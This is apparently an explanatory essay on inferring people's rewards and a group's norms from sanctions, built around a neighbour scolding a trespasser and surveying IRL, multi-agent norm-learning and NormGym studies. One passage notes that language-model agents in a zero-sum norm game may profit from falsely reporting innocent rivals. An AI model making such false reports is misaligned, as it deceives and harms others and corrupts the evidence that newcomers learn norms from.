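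Extra assumptions can narrow down the possible rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if the reward splits into a separate term for each player's action and the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also deals with zero-sum games and aims to recover every reward that fits the observed equilibrium. But the neighbour and the man aren't in a zero-sum game, since both would rather avoid an argument. *DIML* (2026) argues more generally that inferring agents' rewards is ill-posed without additional structure. Its method infers the shared rules that turn everyone's actions into payoffs, which would suit a park with a schedule of fines better than a neighbour with private wishes.

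### Disliking the act or liking to punish

Giving the neighbour her own reward function doesn't settle whether she wants an undisturbed garden or just enjoys telling people off.

Suppose scolding someone on the grass always brings her a net gain of 1. She might get this by preventing a loss of 2, or she might enjoy scolding enough to outweigh the effort. To tell these apart, the learner has to see what she does in other situations, such as when someone keeps to the path or when she could shut a gate to stop people entering the garden. Assume that shutting the gate costs her 1 and prevents one trespass, and that her rationality is still 2.2:

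| What she wants | Chance she scolds someone on the grass | Chance she scolds someone on the path | Chance she shuts the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the grass | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| To scold anyone who passes | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| To scold people on the grass | 90% | 10% | 1% |

The learner can't tell the three explanations apart just by watching her scold people on the grass, however often she does it. Watching how she treats people on the path would show whether she scolds everybody. Someone who enjoys catching trespassers looks exactly like someone protecting her flowers until there is a chance to prevent the trespass. If the learner thinks those two explanations are equally likely, seeing her shut the gate raises the probability that she is protecting her flowers to about 99%.

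A learner that takes part in the game can create some of this variety itself. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) studied two-player games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it noisily. They proved that in some games, watching the follower respond to one fixed policy cannot guarantee that the leader will find a good strategy, even with unlimited data. Part of the follower's reward may matter only when the leader follows a different policy.

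Their algorithm instead chooses policies that will draw informative responses. The leader's shortfall from its best possible strategy shrinks roughly as 1/√K over K interactions, so halving it takes about four times as many interactions. They proved that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest cases, apart from logarithmic factors. They tested the algorithm in artificial games and in a simulation of rangers trying to anticipate poachers, and found that choosing the interactions improved both the inferred reward and the leader's decisions.

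In the garden, a robot could alternate between the path and the grass to see which routes the neighbour objects to. But it would have to tread on her flowers to find out whether she minds, much as a TAMER robot has to misbehave to learn. Watching how she reacts to passers-by would do her less harm.

The neighbour might also scold the man because she wishes him ill. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate what agents want for themselves from how much they care about others. In their model, agent i in a group of n agents acts on the reward

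Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) Σ rₖ

where rᵢ is its own intrinsic reward and the sum covers the intrinsic rewards of the others. A positive λᵢ means that the agent cares about their welfare. At zero it ignores them, and at a negative value it gains from their losses.

Watching one group isn't enough to recover the intrinsic rewards, even if the learner knows every λ. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the learner can recover them, up to a constant, if it observes each agent in two groups whose behaviour differs sufficiently. Adding one agent can be enough, because the agents can then be regrouped into new combinations. In simulated games, including a cooking game with antisocial chefs, their method accurately recovered both the intrinsic rewards and the levels of altruism. When they tried to produce kinder behaviour from rewards that mixed intrinsic rewards with altruism, the agents could become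 hostile.

They didn't model punishment, but their approach suggests observing how the neighbour treats the postman as well as the man. It assumes that an agent has the same λ towards everyone, so it could represent a generally spiteful neighbour but not one with a grudge against this particular man. It also assumes that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, which is more plausible for old neighbours than for a neighbour and a stranger who doesn't know she cares about the grass.

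### Weighing several people's wishes

Once the learner has separate rewards for the man and the neighbour, it still has to decide how to act when those rewards conflict. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines rewards from several demonstrators, first learning a reward from each one's trajectories with a version of IRL. An agent then trains on a weighted mixture of these rewards, shows another person pairs of its own trajectories to compare, and adjusts the weights to fit the answers.

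The reward of trajectory A is w·r(A), where r(A) lists A's score under each reward function and w lists the functions' weights. The answers follow the same formula as in ranking methods, so this is reward-rational choice with two options, except that the learner is uncertain about the weights instead of the reward functions. The learner chooses pairs for which either answer would rule out many possible weights.

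In one simulation, an agent had 75 time steps to rescue six lost people and spend time at a fire extinguisher. A hand-written reward covered the fire, 50 demonstrations showed an agent rescuing people, and comparisons gave rescues priority. With 25 comparisons, a method that combined all three sources rescued 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. Even with 1,000 comparisons, a method that learned from comparisons alone rescued 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps there. Because the second method had no demonstrations or hand-written reward, the result is better evidence that combining sources helps than that one kind of feedback is superior.

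In a delivery task, one demonstrator helped people and another cleaned tiles, but both avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues then had a simulated judge prefer whichever trajectory broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because both learned rewards favoured avoiding vases and the weights on those rewards couldn't be negative. They point out that this protection works only if all the demonstrators behave safely.

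The same restriction limits what such a system could learn from a scolding. If none of the demonstrators care about the garden, no mixture of their rewards includes a penalty for crossing it, and a preference for routes that avoid it can't add one. The system needs a separate reward for the neighbour's wishes, inferred from either her demonstrations or her scolding.

### If the model of the scolder is wrong

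All these inferences depend on assumptions about how people choose. In the published reviews of Jeon and colleagues' *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer asked how well the formula fits real people, since the entire inference rests on it, and how sensitive the inference is to a wrong β. Another objected that the formula ignored the effort of giving feedback. The final paper notes that the formula could include this effort, as the garden calculation does. It is harder to judge how well the formula fits real people from the paper's experiments, or from Peschl and colleagues', because programs supplied all the feedback.

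Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied what happens when a learner assumes one model of behaviour and the person follows another. They counted an inferred reward as close enough if it had the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranked all policies in the same order. The assumption that people are optimal was highly sensitive to error. Noisily rational choice was robust to at least moderate error, and maximum causal entropy, the step-by-step version of Ziebart and colleagues' method, was in between. None of the three was robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how the environment responds to actions.

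These results concern ordinary IRL with unlimited data, but the scolding calculation has similar weaknesses. Suppose the learner has seen the neighbour notice hundreds of walks across one garden tile and knows the share p that she scolded. Solving the earlier formula for the penalty gives

c = k + ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

where k is the cost of scolding. The answer depends on what the learner assumes about β and k:

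| Assumed rationality | Assumed cost of scolding | Penalty if she scolds 90% of trespassers | Penalty if she scolds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | −1.2 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2.2 | −1 (she enjoys it) | 0.0 | −2.0 |

If she scolds 90% of trespassers, a wrong β changes the size of the inferred penalty, but the learner still keeps to the path. A wrong cost can make the penalty disappear. If she scolds only 10%, some errors produce a negative penalty, which would mean that she likes to see people in her flower beds. A learner that believed this would deliberately walk on the flower beds.

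The inferred penalty also depends on her view of the future. A penalty of 2 per walk explains her scolding if she wants to prevent one more walk. If she expects the scolding to prevent ten walks and gives them all full weight, a penalty of 0.2 per walk explains it equally well. A learner that misjudges how far ahead she is thinking, or how effective she expects the scolding to be, can therefore get the penalty wrong by a factor of ten.

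The learner may also have the wrong list of options. Suppose the neighbour could have politely asked the man to use the path, which would have worked just as well and reduced her reward by only 0.5. If the learner includes this option, one scolding raises the probability of a garden penalty to 76% instead of 90%, because someone who only wanted to protect the garden would probably have asked nicely. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk of using implicit options.

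One reply is that a learner that ignores the scolding also relies on a model of the neighbour, because it implicitly assumes that she would scold the man just as often if she didn't care about the garden. Some reward-based methods subtract a fixed number of points for each scolding, which assumes that her reactions are already proportionate. An approximate model of why she scolds may be less misleading than either assumption.

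*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes two existing ways to reduce the error: adding detail to the model by hand or learning the model from data. In the garden example, the learner could use the second method if it didn't know β or the cost of scolding, k. Suppose it sees the neighbour scold 10% of people on the path and 90% of those who cross one garden tile. The first rate gives βk = 2.2 and the second gives β(c − k) = 2.2, so the penalty, c, must be twice the cost of scolding. If she scolded 90% of people in both places, the penalty would be zero and the cost of scolding would be negative, meaning that she enjoys it.

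This still gives only a ratio, so to decide whether a delivery is worth crossing the garden for, the robot would need to compare how bad scolding is for the neighbour with the value of the delivery. The calculation also assumes that her reactions depend only on where people walk. If she is prejudiced against some of the people who use the grass, the robot would treat her scolding of them as evidence about the garden unless the designer had included who was walking.

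## The view that sanctions reveal the norms of a group

On the view that sanctions reveal a group's norms, a scolding is evidence about the norm more than about the scolder's own reward function. A norm is a shared idea of what people may, must or must not do, which they usually uphold with sanctions. A learner that tries to infer what one neighbour cares about has to allow for her temper and her prejudices. If the people on her street share a standard about gardens, the learner can instead infer what the whole street disapproves of.

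On this view, the number of people who object matters more than the number of objections. Suppose 60% of residents scold every trespasser they see if their street has a norm against crossing gardens, and 10% do so for their own reasons if it has none. For a learner that starts with even odds, one scolding raises the probability of a norm to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If the same resident scolds four more trespassers, the probability stays at 86%, because anyone who scolds one trespasser scolds every one she sees, whether or not there is a norm. A scolding from a second resident raises it to 97%.

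The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls values "the equilibria of a normative system" and argues that machines should align with those equilibria (*How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of her 2020 talk). Her example is a red light. The written rule is to stop, but someone who sees many drivers run red lights on empty roads at night may conclude that people there accept it.

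*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses an example from ethnography to show what IRL could miss. Awá men in Brazil spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow, and carry far more arrows than they need. In one season they took 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of them. A machine that learned arrow-making through IRL might keep the steps that help an arrow fly and drop the rest. But one man makes arrows 2.3 metres long with brightly coloured feathers, when the others' arrows are at most 1.7 metres. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

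The mockery shows that makers are required to make arrows in the usual way. Without it, an IRL learner whose features included colour might still have copied the dark feathers, but it would have treated them as merely a preference of the makers.

### Learning from a public record of sanctions

The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues built learn their group's norms from a public record of sanctions. Each agent can fire a beam at others nearby, so it has an opportunity to sanction whenever another agent is in range. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval. The record, which every agent receives, lists all these opportunities and shows what the potential punisher could see and what it did. As a real-world equivalent, Vinitsky and colleagues imagine cars that log each time a driver honks at another or could have honked but didn't.

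A record like this helps with the neighbour who misses half the walks, because it separates someone who saw an act and said nothing from someone who wasn't there. However, it counts every silence as approval, and a resident may keep quiet only because scolding people is unpleasant.

Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that takes an image of the scene and outputs Ψ, its estimate of the probability that the group would disapprove. For each opportunity, the classifier's error is

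−z log Ψ − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ)

where z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it held fire. If the agent fired, the error is about 0.1 for a classifier that had put the probability at 0.9, and 2.3 for one that had put it at 0.1. Training adjusts the network to make these errors smaller.

The agent also receives an internal reward for punishing as the group does:

| What the agent does | Classifier's estimate Ψ | Internal reward |
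|---|---|---|
| Fires | 0.5 or more | +α |
| Fires | Below 0.5 | −β |
| Holds fire | Any | 0 |

In the main experiments, β was twice α. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the sum of this internal reward and the reward from the game. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 time steps, and a second hit soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes the agent for another 25. Agents therefore have reason both to punish what the group punishes and to avoid doing it themselves.

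Agents pass up most opportunities to shoot. When training the classifier, Vinitsky and colleagues average its errors on shots and on non-shots separately and weight the two averages equally. A well-trained classifier therefore outputs more than 0.5 for any situation in which agents shoot more often than average. Suppose agents fire at 3% of opportunities overall, but at 4% when the other agent is grey. The classifier's output, Ψ, is then about 0.57 for grey agents, so every agent has a motive to shoot them, even though the group passed up 96% of the opportunities to do so. This helps explain what Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect, in which weak patterns in early, nearly random behaviour grow into norms.

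### Norms that helped and norms that nobody wanted

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games. In one, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the berry patches, so the group does best by planting a single colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, the other half get twice as much from green, and all would rather eat than plant. In the other game, agents eat apples, which grow faster the more one kind of pollution outweighs the other. The group therefore has to agree on which kind to clean, and some agents have to do the cleaning. In both games an agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, and agents that only eat tend to be grey.

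The comparison agents used the same learning algorithm, A3C, but had no motive to punish as the group does. Over 20 runs of the berry game and ten of the cleaning game, groups with the motive earned more on average. In the berry game, the most common colour took up more than half of the patches on average. Agents with the motive fired the beam about as often as the comparison agents in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so they didn't earn more by shooting less. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the gain came from how they used the beam. Agents that trained their classifiers only on sanctions they had seen themselves did worse than those with the public record, but still better than the comparison agents.

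Outcomes varied widely between runs, and some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and to shoot those that planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the group kept doing it. An observer who inferred from the sanctions that these agents preferred blue berries would be wrong about all of them. Sanctions can therefore be good evidence of a group's norms even when they are poor evidence of its members' preferences.

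A sanction can also be poor evidence of a norm, because agents have other reasons to harm each other. In both games, shooting a rival leaves more food for the shooter. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first norm their classifiers learned may have been simply to shoot anyone who might compete for a visible berry. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies a setting with a similar temptation. Language-model agents compete for rewards under norms given in their instructions, and they can report one another for breaking them. In the simplest version, every report removes the agent it names, and that agent earns nothing from then on. Because the rewards are zero-sum, an agent may profit from reporting a rival that has done nothing wrong, and a newcomer who tried to learn the norms from those reports would be misled.

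### A poisonous berry and a harmless one

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) fixes the norms in advance and studies how agents learn to enforce and obey them. Eight agents at a time search a small world for berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, each further berry is worth only 1 point to it. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one was poisonous.

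In the first of three conditions, no berry is taboo. In the second, the poisonous berry is taboo, and an agent that eats one is marked by a change of colour that only the other agents can see. In the third, one harmless berry is also taboo, and eating it marks the agent in the same way. Any agent can punish another with a beam, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. If the target is marked, the user also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The group still loses 20 points each time, roughly what it loses when a poisoned agent eats seven berries.

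Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with one or two taboos soon spent less time poisoned, and after the early learning they earned more reward than groups without taboos, even counting the reward lost to punishments.

The agents first learned to stop punishing unmarked agents, then to punish marked ones, and finally to avoid taboo berries. The payoffs suggest that avoidance came last because it benefits an agent only once enough others have learned to punish. A harmless taboo berry gives 4 points and a punishment takes away 35, so eating the berry raises an agent's expected score unless the chance of punishment is above 4/35, or about 11%.

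The pointless taboo helped in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the groups with one taboo to the groups with two. The groups with two taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), although the result for the sixth was not significant after correcting for testing ten periods. With 15 groups in each condition, the test statistics imply gaps of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations. These differences were large but didn't last to the end of training.

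Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever the agent has eaten, and two taboos produce more marked agents to practise on. Better punishment then makes it easier for everyone to learn to avoid the poison. To check this, they took agents out of the game at various points in training and put each one in an empty room with a single object. Agents from groups with the extra taboo were quicker to punish a marked agent and less inclined to approach a poisonous berry. Among groups where only the poison was taboo, those that punished more early on also spent less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). With both taboos the correlation was weaker and not significant (r = −0.39, p = 0.15).

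This experiment is more informative about how groups come to enforce norms than about how a learner can infer them. The punishers didn't have to work out what was forbidden, because the change of colour revealed it. Köster and colleagues also set a large reward for punishing, and they note that they haven't shown punishment would arise without it.

The agents also couldn't tell from the sanctions which taboo mattered, because eating either berry led to the same mark and the same punishment. An agent that obeyed both taboos avoided the poison without having learned that there was any poison.

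### What trivial rules show about important ones

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier found a different use for pointless rules, which they call "silly rules". People who follow such a rule may care about it deeply, but breaking it does no direct material harm to anyone else. In their model, group members know all the rules from the start but don't know how many of the others are willing to punish violations.

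Each interaction involves a victim, a bystander and an outsider who may break a rule. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider complies and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is pointless, the victim's payoff is 0 either way. With a share θ of punishers in the group, an important interaction is worth on average

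θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1

to the victim, so staying in the group makes sense only if more than half of its members are punishers. Anyone who leaves gets 0 from then on.

Members estimate θ from the bystanders they meet. The estimate is a / (a + b), where a goes up by 1 for every punisher and b by 1 for every non-punisher. A member who starts with a = 1.2 and b = 0.8 has a low-confidence estimate of 60%. If the first bystander is a non-punisher, the estimate drops to 1.2/3, or 40%, and the member may leave a group that was worth staying in. If nine out of ten interactions involve pointless rules, the member has typically met ten bystanders by the time one important rule has come up. If six of them were punishers, the estimate is 7.2/12, which is still 60%, but the member has much better grounds for it.

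Producing this information slightly lowers a punisher's payoff in every interaction, because she has to signal that she is a punisher. If θ is 0.6, an important interaction is worth 0.2 on average to the victim. If each signal lowers her payoff by 0.02, ten signals cancel that gain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. In one setting, 60% of members were punishers, members were unsure of this, and signalling was only a small burden. About 75% of the groups in which pointless rules governed nine in ten interactions survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer pointless rules lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40% were punishers, groups with many pointless rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members because they no longer benefited from belonging. Pointless rules were harmful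 only when members were confident that most of the others would punish.

A learner watching the neighbour's street could use small reactions in the same way. If residents still complain when someone puts the bins out on the wrong day, they would probably also enforce a rule against digging up flower beds, even if the learner has never seen anyone do that. But the learner would need another source to know that the street has such a rule, because the complaints about bins are evidence only that residents object when someone breaks a rule.

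### When nobody breaks the rule

When people obey a norm, a learner can be left without sanctions to learn from, as when the man kept to the path because he expected a scolding. In the foraging experiment, punishments became more frequent as agents learned to punish, then declined as agents ate fewer taboo berries. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, members learn from the signals alone, and nobody has to carry out a punishment.

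Suppose a newcomer watches 200 people pass a garden, and residents scold 60% of those who step on it. If 5% of passers-by step on the garden, the newcomer has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one scolding. If the norm is so effective that only one passer-by in a thousand steps on it, the chance is 11%. The newcomer may still learn something from what people avoid, since some norms can be inferred from compliance alone.

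A neural network that keeps training after the violations stop may also lose what it learned earlier. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers train throughout the cleaning game, the groups' earnings rose quickly and then fell. They suggest that the classifiers may have forgotten how to treat a behaviour that had disappeared from the record, so that it came back. Alternatively, agents may have kept firing at random after most of the group had begun to cooperate, so that the classifiers learned to classify cooperation as disapproved. They couldn't establish which explanation was right, and in their main experiments they stopped training the classifiers after 50 million time steps. This prevents the classifiers from forgetting the norm, but also from learning that it has changed.

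A Bayesian learner with a fixed model keeps its beliefs about a norm when it stops receiving evidence. But a norm that nobody breaks may have lapsed without anyone testing it. Trivial rules help because people break them more often, and the reactions show whether anyone is still enforcing rules.

Another remedy is a source of rules that doesn't depend on violations. *Altared Environments* adds a visible institution, an "altar", which shows agents how the group classifies behaviour. Agents trained with the altar did better than agents whose environment had hidden rules. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the rules people enforce can easily differ from the ones they announce, so a learner would still have to check the altar against what people do.

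### Newcomers who have to watch others

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the shortage of evidence by ensuring that at least one resident breaks the norm in every learning episode. A newcomer joins between five and nine others in a simulated place, such as a café or a clothes shop, and has 200 time steps to learn the norm. The 50 possible norms are arbitrary, so a model can't recall them from its training. Some forbid a zone or an exit, while others require people to queue in a zigzag or take seats in a certain order. When anyone breaks the norm, a red cross visible to everyone appears on them for one step. The newcomer must then complete a task without breaking the norm, in situations where the shortest route always breaks it.

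Li and colleagues trained two versions of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent from scratch on each norm for a million steps. Both did badly, succeeding 8.0% and 12.7% of the time in the layout they had trained in, and 2.0% of the time in new ones. One version completed every task when there were no penalties for violations and collisions, so the tasks themselves weren't too hard for it.

Agents based on large language models did better. In the layout where they had learned the norm, Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 55.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. People reached 88.0% on half of the norms, but this figure counts only the best performance on each norm.

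The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after they were punished for breaking it themselves, less after they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must keep their distance from members of other social groups. It then saw others break this supposed norm 173 times without a penalty, but gave up the belief only after a penalty for a move of its own. Human participants, by contrast, mostly reported relying on watching others, or relying equally on that and on their own violations. Training a small model on related exercises raised its success rate on new norms from 0% to 13.7% at best, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

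This weakness undermines one of the main reasons for using public sanctions, which is that a learner can find out what is forbidden without doing it. A newcomer that learns only from its own punishments has to break a norm to discover it, like the robot that had to drive into the compost heap. Real streets would also be harder than NormGym, where the norm never changes and every violation draws an immediate, visible sanction.

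### When the group punishes the wrong things

Groups also enforce norms they would be better off without. If most residents of a street scold any stranger who sits on a bench, a learner that interprets sanctions correctly will conclude that strangers may not sit there. Vinitsky and colleagues mention norms that preserve inefficient economic systems or discriminate unfairly against some people, and they accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises the related problem of outdated norms. A robot that learned norms from children's stories written twenty years ago might perpetuate parenting standards that people have since dropped.

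One reply is that a robot can learn a norm without adopting it. A designer can keep Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier and leave out the reward for punishing. The robot can then warn a stranger that someone may object, but it won't object itself. This division is reasonable, but it leaves the robot without a way to decide which norms to follow, and it removes the part of the design that made the groups more successful.

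Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the learner should at least distinguish important rules from pointless ones. If it treats all enforced rules as equally important, it will behave acceptably in ordinary circumstances but badly when obeying all of them would have very bad consequences. A robot carrying urgent medicine should be willing to break a dress code before it breaks a speed limit. A learner that doesn't make the distinction will also make poor predictions in a new town, because important rules usually differ between places for a reason, while pointless ones can differ arbitrarily.

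The learner may not be able to tell the difference from the sanctions alone, as in the example of the two berries, so it also has to look at what happens to other people when someone breaks the rule. Even then, the distinction doesn't identify harmful norms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an important rule as one where compliance brings direct payoffs to somebody else. A rule that keeps strangers off the best land meets this definition, because it benefits the people who already have the land.

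Others give the learner a second standard for judging norms. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) gives each agent an ethics module alongside its norms module, to make the norms that emerge in the society fairer. The ethics module draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements largely by how they treat the worst-off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social role instead of anyone's preferences. Either approach could rule out a norm against strangers on benches. But the second standard can't come from the group's sanctions, because it has to be able to overrule them, so somebody else has to choose and defend it.

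Hadfield answers partly that norms change, and that institutions such as courts can settle what is acceptable when circumstances change. A learner that keeps watching would then follow the group as it improves. This works less well if machines do part of the punishing. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls for AI systems that help enforce norms as well as obey them. Suppose two of the ten residents on a street scold trespassers, and ten robots learn from the record that trespassing draws more scolding than most behaviour. If all ten robots start scolding too, a newcomer will find that 12 of the street's 20 members, or 60%, scold trespassers, although the other eight residents never minded. The robots' scoldings would also enter the record and confirm what they had learned, unless the record showed which sanctions came from people.

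## The view that norms need explicit rules, not a reward function

The neighbour may have scolded the man because he hadn't asked to cross her garden. If so, whether a step onto a given tile is rude depends on whether he asked first. A reward function over states and actions gives that step the same number either way.

Arnold and colleagues therefore argue that machines should represent norms explicitly, as rules that people can inspect and correct. On this view, adding scoldings to IRL doesn't solve the problem. The learner gets more evidence about which acts are bad, but it must still represent what it learns as a reward function, and some norms can't be represented that way.

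### One place with two right answers

Their counterexample has three states, which we can think of as a depot, a crossroads and a house. From the depot or the house, a robot can only go to the crossroads, and from there it can go to either. Under the two norms, a robot that came from the depot must go on to the house, and a robot that came from the house must not go back there.

A robot that obeys both norms goes back and forth, so at the crossroads it turns towards the house on one visit and towards the depot on the next, even though the state is the same both times. But for any reward over states and actions, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state earns at least as much as any other policy. A reward can at best make the two turns equally good, which gives the robot no reason to pick the right one.

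Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate of any such policy at 50%. That is correct for a robot that reaches the crossroads equally often from each side, but the robot's own turns determine which side it comes from. If it turns towards the house with probability x, the long-run share of wrong turns is

x² + (1 − x)²

The lowest value is 1/2, when x is 1/2, so the best a robot without memory can do is toss a coin. A robot that always turns towards the house keeps coming back from the house, so every turn after the first is wrong.

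Scolding doesn't help. Suppose the coin-tossing robot gets a scolding of −1 for every wrong turn. Half of its turns towards the house and half of its turns towards the depot are wrong, so a learner that predicts reactions from the state and the action, as TAMER does, will predict −0.5 for both.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested IRL on a norm about consent. A simulated robot should care for a patient only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. At each step, the patient consents with probability 0.1, withdraws consent with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. A program that knew the norm demonstrated it in 30 runs of 30 steps, and a standard IRL algorithm inferred a reward from those runs. In each of 500 trials, the learned policy did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps.

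The consent example is weaker evidence than the crossroads because its state already contains enough memory to follow the norm. The state records whether the patient has just given or withdrawn consent and whether the robot gave care at the previous step. The robot can therefore follow the norm by obeying any new signal and otherwise repeating its last action. A reward of 1 for each step that follows this policy makes it the best one.

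The algorithm couldn't find that reward because it gave each of the six possible states a value, regardless of what the robot did there. The patient's next signal doesn't depend on the robot's action, so under such a reward the same action is best in every state. The robot therefore either always gives care or never does, and is wrong about half the time. A designer could easily fix this by making the reward depend on actions as well, but that would not fix the crossroads example.

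### Putting the history into the state

The obvious reply is to add the missing history to the state. If the crossroads becomes two states, one for arriving from the depot and one for arriving from the house, a reward of 1 for each correct turn is enough. In the garden example, the state could include whether the man has asked.

Arnold and colleagues accept this but point out that IRL doesn't tell the designer what to add. The safe choice is to record everything, but then the agent never visits the same state twice and can't generalise from one visit to the next. Even on the three-by-three grid, where each tile has at least two neighbours, a robot that makes 30 moves has more than a billion possible histories. Recording only 20 yes-or-no facts about the past still multiplies the number of states by about a million.

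Kasenberg and colleagues overstate the problem when they add that knowing in advance which parts of the history will matter is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". A designer can guess that requests and permissions often matter without knowing whether people on this street expect visitors to ask. A learner also doesn't have to deal with a million states one by one if the reward is a weighted sum of features, because "on the garden without having asked" can be a single feature. But somebody still has to propose that feature from among many possible combinations, since 20 facts can form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

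A learner could also work out for itself what to remember. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, might do this while it learns the reward. But they object that people may be unable to read what such a network has stored, and they think this may make these networks unsuitable for ethics.

### Rules that specify what to remember

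An alternative is to search for the norm itself, written in a language that can refer to time. Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

| Formula | Meaning in the garden |
|---|---|
| G ¬garden | Never step on the garden |
| F house | Reach the house at some point |
| G (garden → X path) | After any step on the garden, return to the path at once |
| ¬garden U asked | Stay off the garden until you have asked |

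The last formula is slightly too strong because "until" requires the man to ask eventually. Even if he never went near the garden, he would break the rule by never asking. Adding "or G ¬garden" corrects this.

A computer can translate each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and moves between a limited number of states. For the rule about asking, the automaton starts in "not asked". If the man asks, it moves to "asked" and stays there. If he steps on the garden first, it moves to "broken". The planner then treats each combination of a tile and an automaton state as one state, so nine tiles and three automaton states make 27. This is the enlarged state space that the defender of IRL wanted, but here the rule determines what it contains, so a search over rules is also a search over which past events the state records.

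In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) infer temporal logic formulas from demonstrations. They measure how badly a trajectory breaks a rule by its violation cost, the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete for the rest to obey the rule, with later steps counting for less. A good formula is short and has a much lower violation cost for the observed behaviour than for random behaviour. The comparison with random behaviour is needed because a formula that permits everything fits any behaviour perfectly.

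On the garden's six routes, without discounting, a walk along the path has a violation cost of 0 for the rule "never step on the garden", while a random walker's average cost is 1.83. The path walk therefore scores 0 − 1.83 = −1.83 for this rule, where lower is better. It scores only −0.67 for "never enter the central tile", because random walkers enter that tile less often than they enter the garden. The scolded walk crosses one garden tile, so it scores 1 − 1.83 = −0.83 for the garden rule. That score, which is calculated without using the scolding, is mild support for the rule the walk broke.

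Kasenberg and Scheutz search for formulas using genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates. They tested this method in two simple simulated worlds. In their later paper, Kasenberg and colleagues also applied it to demonstrators that had no norms and maximised randomly chosen rewards on a four-by-four grid. In many of the 50 trials, a learner that followed the inferred rules earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator.

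Kasenberg and colleagues didn't run norm inference on the consent norm. They say that it could find the norm in principle, since temporal logic can express it, but that the search would take a long time. They therefore report that IRL fails on a norm-governed demonstrator, but have no result for norm inference on the same task. Norm inference also needs someone to supply the basic terms, such as "asked" and "garden". They acknowledge this and reply that IRL usually needs features too.

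### What permitted examples can't settle

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied how learners identify a language, which he defined as any set of strings of symbols. If each string lists the events of a walk, the walks that a norm permits form a language. His abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, distinguishes two sources of information. A "text" presents only the permitted strings, in any order, each at least once. An "informant" goes through all the strings and labels each one as permitted or forbidden. The learner guesses the language after each string. It succeeds on a class of languages if its guesses eventually become correct and never change again, whichever language in the class is the true one.

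For some classes of rules, no learner can learn every rule from a text alone. One such class contains the norms "cross the garden at most n times a year", for each whole number n, and "cross as often as you like". Each example in the text is a year in which nobody broke the norm.

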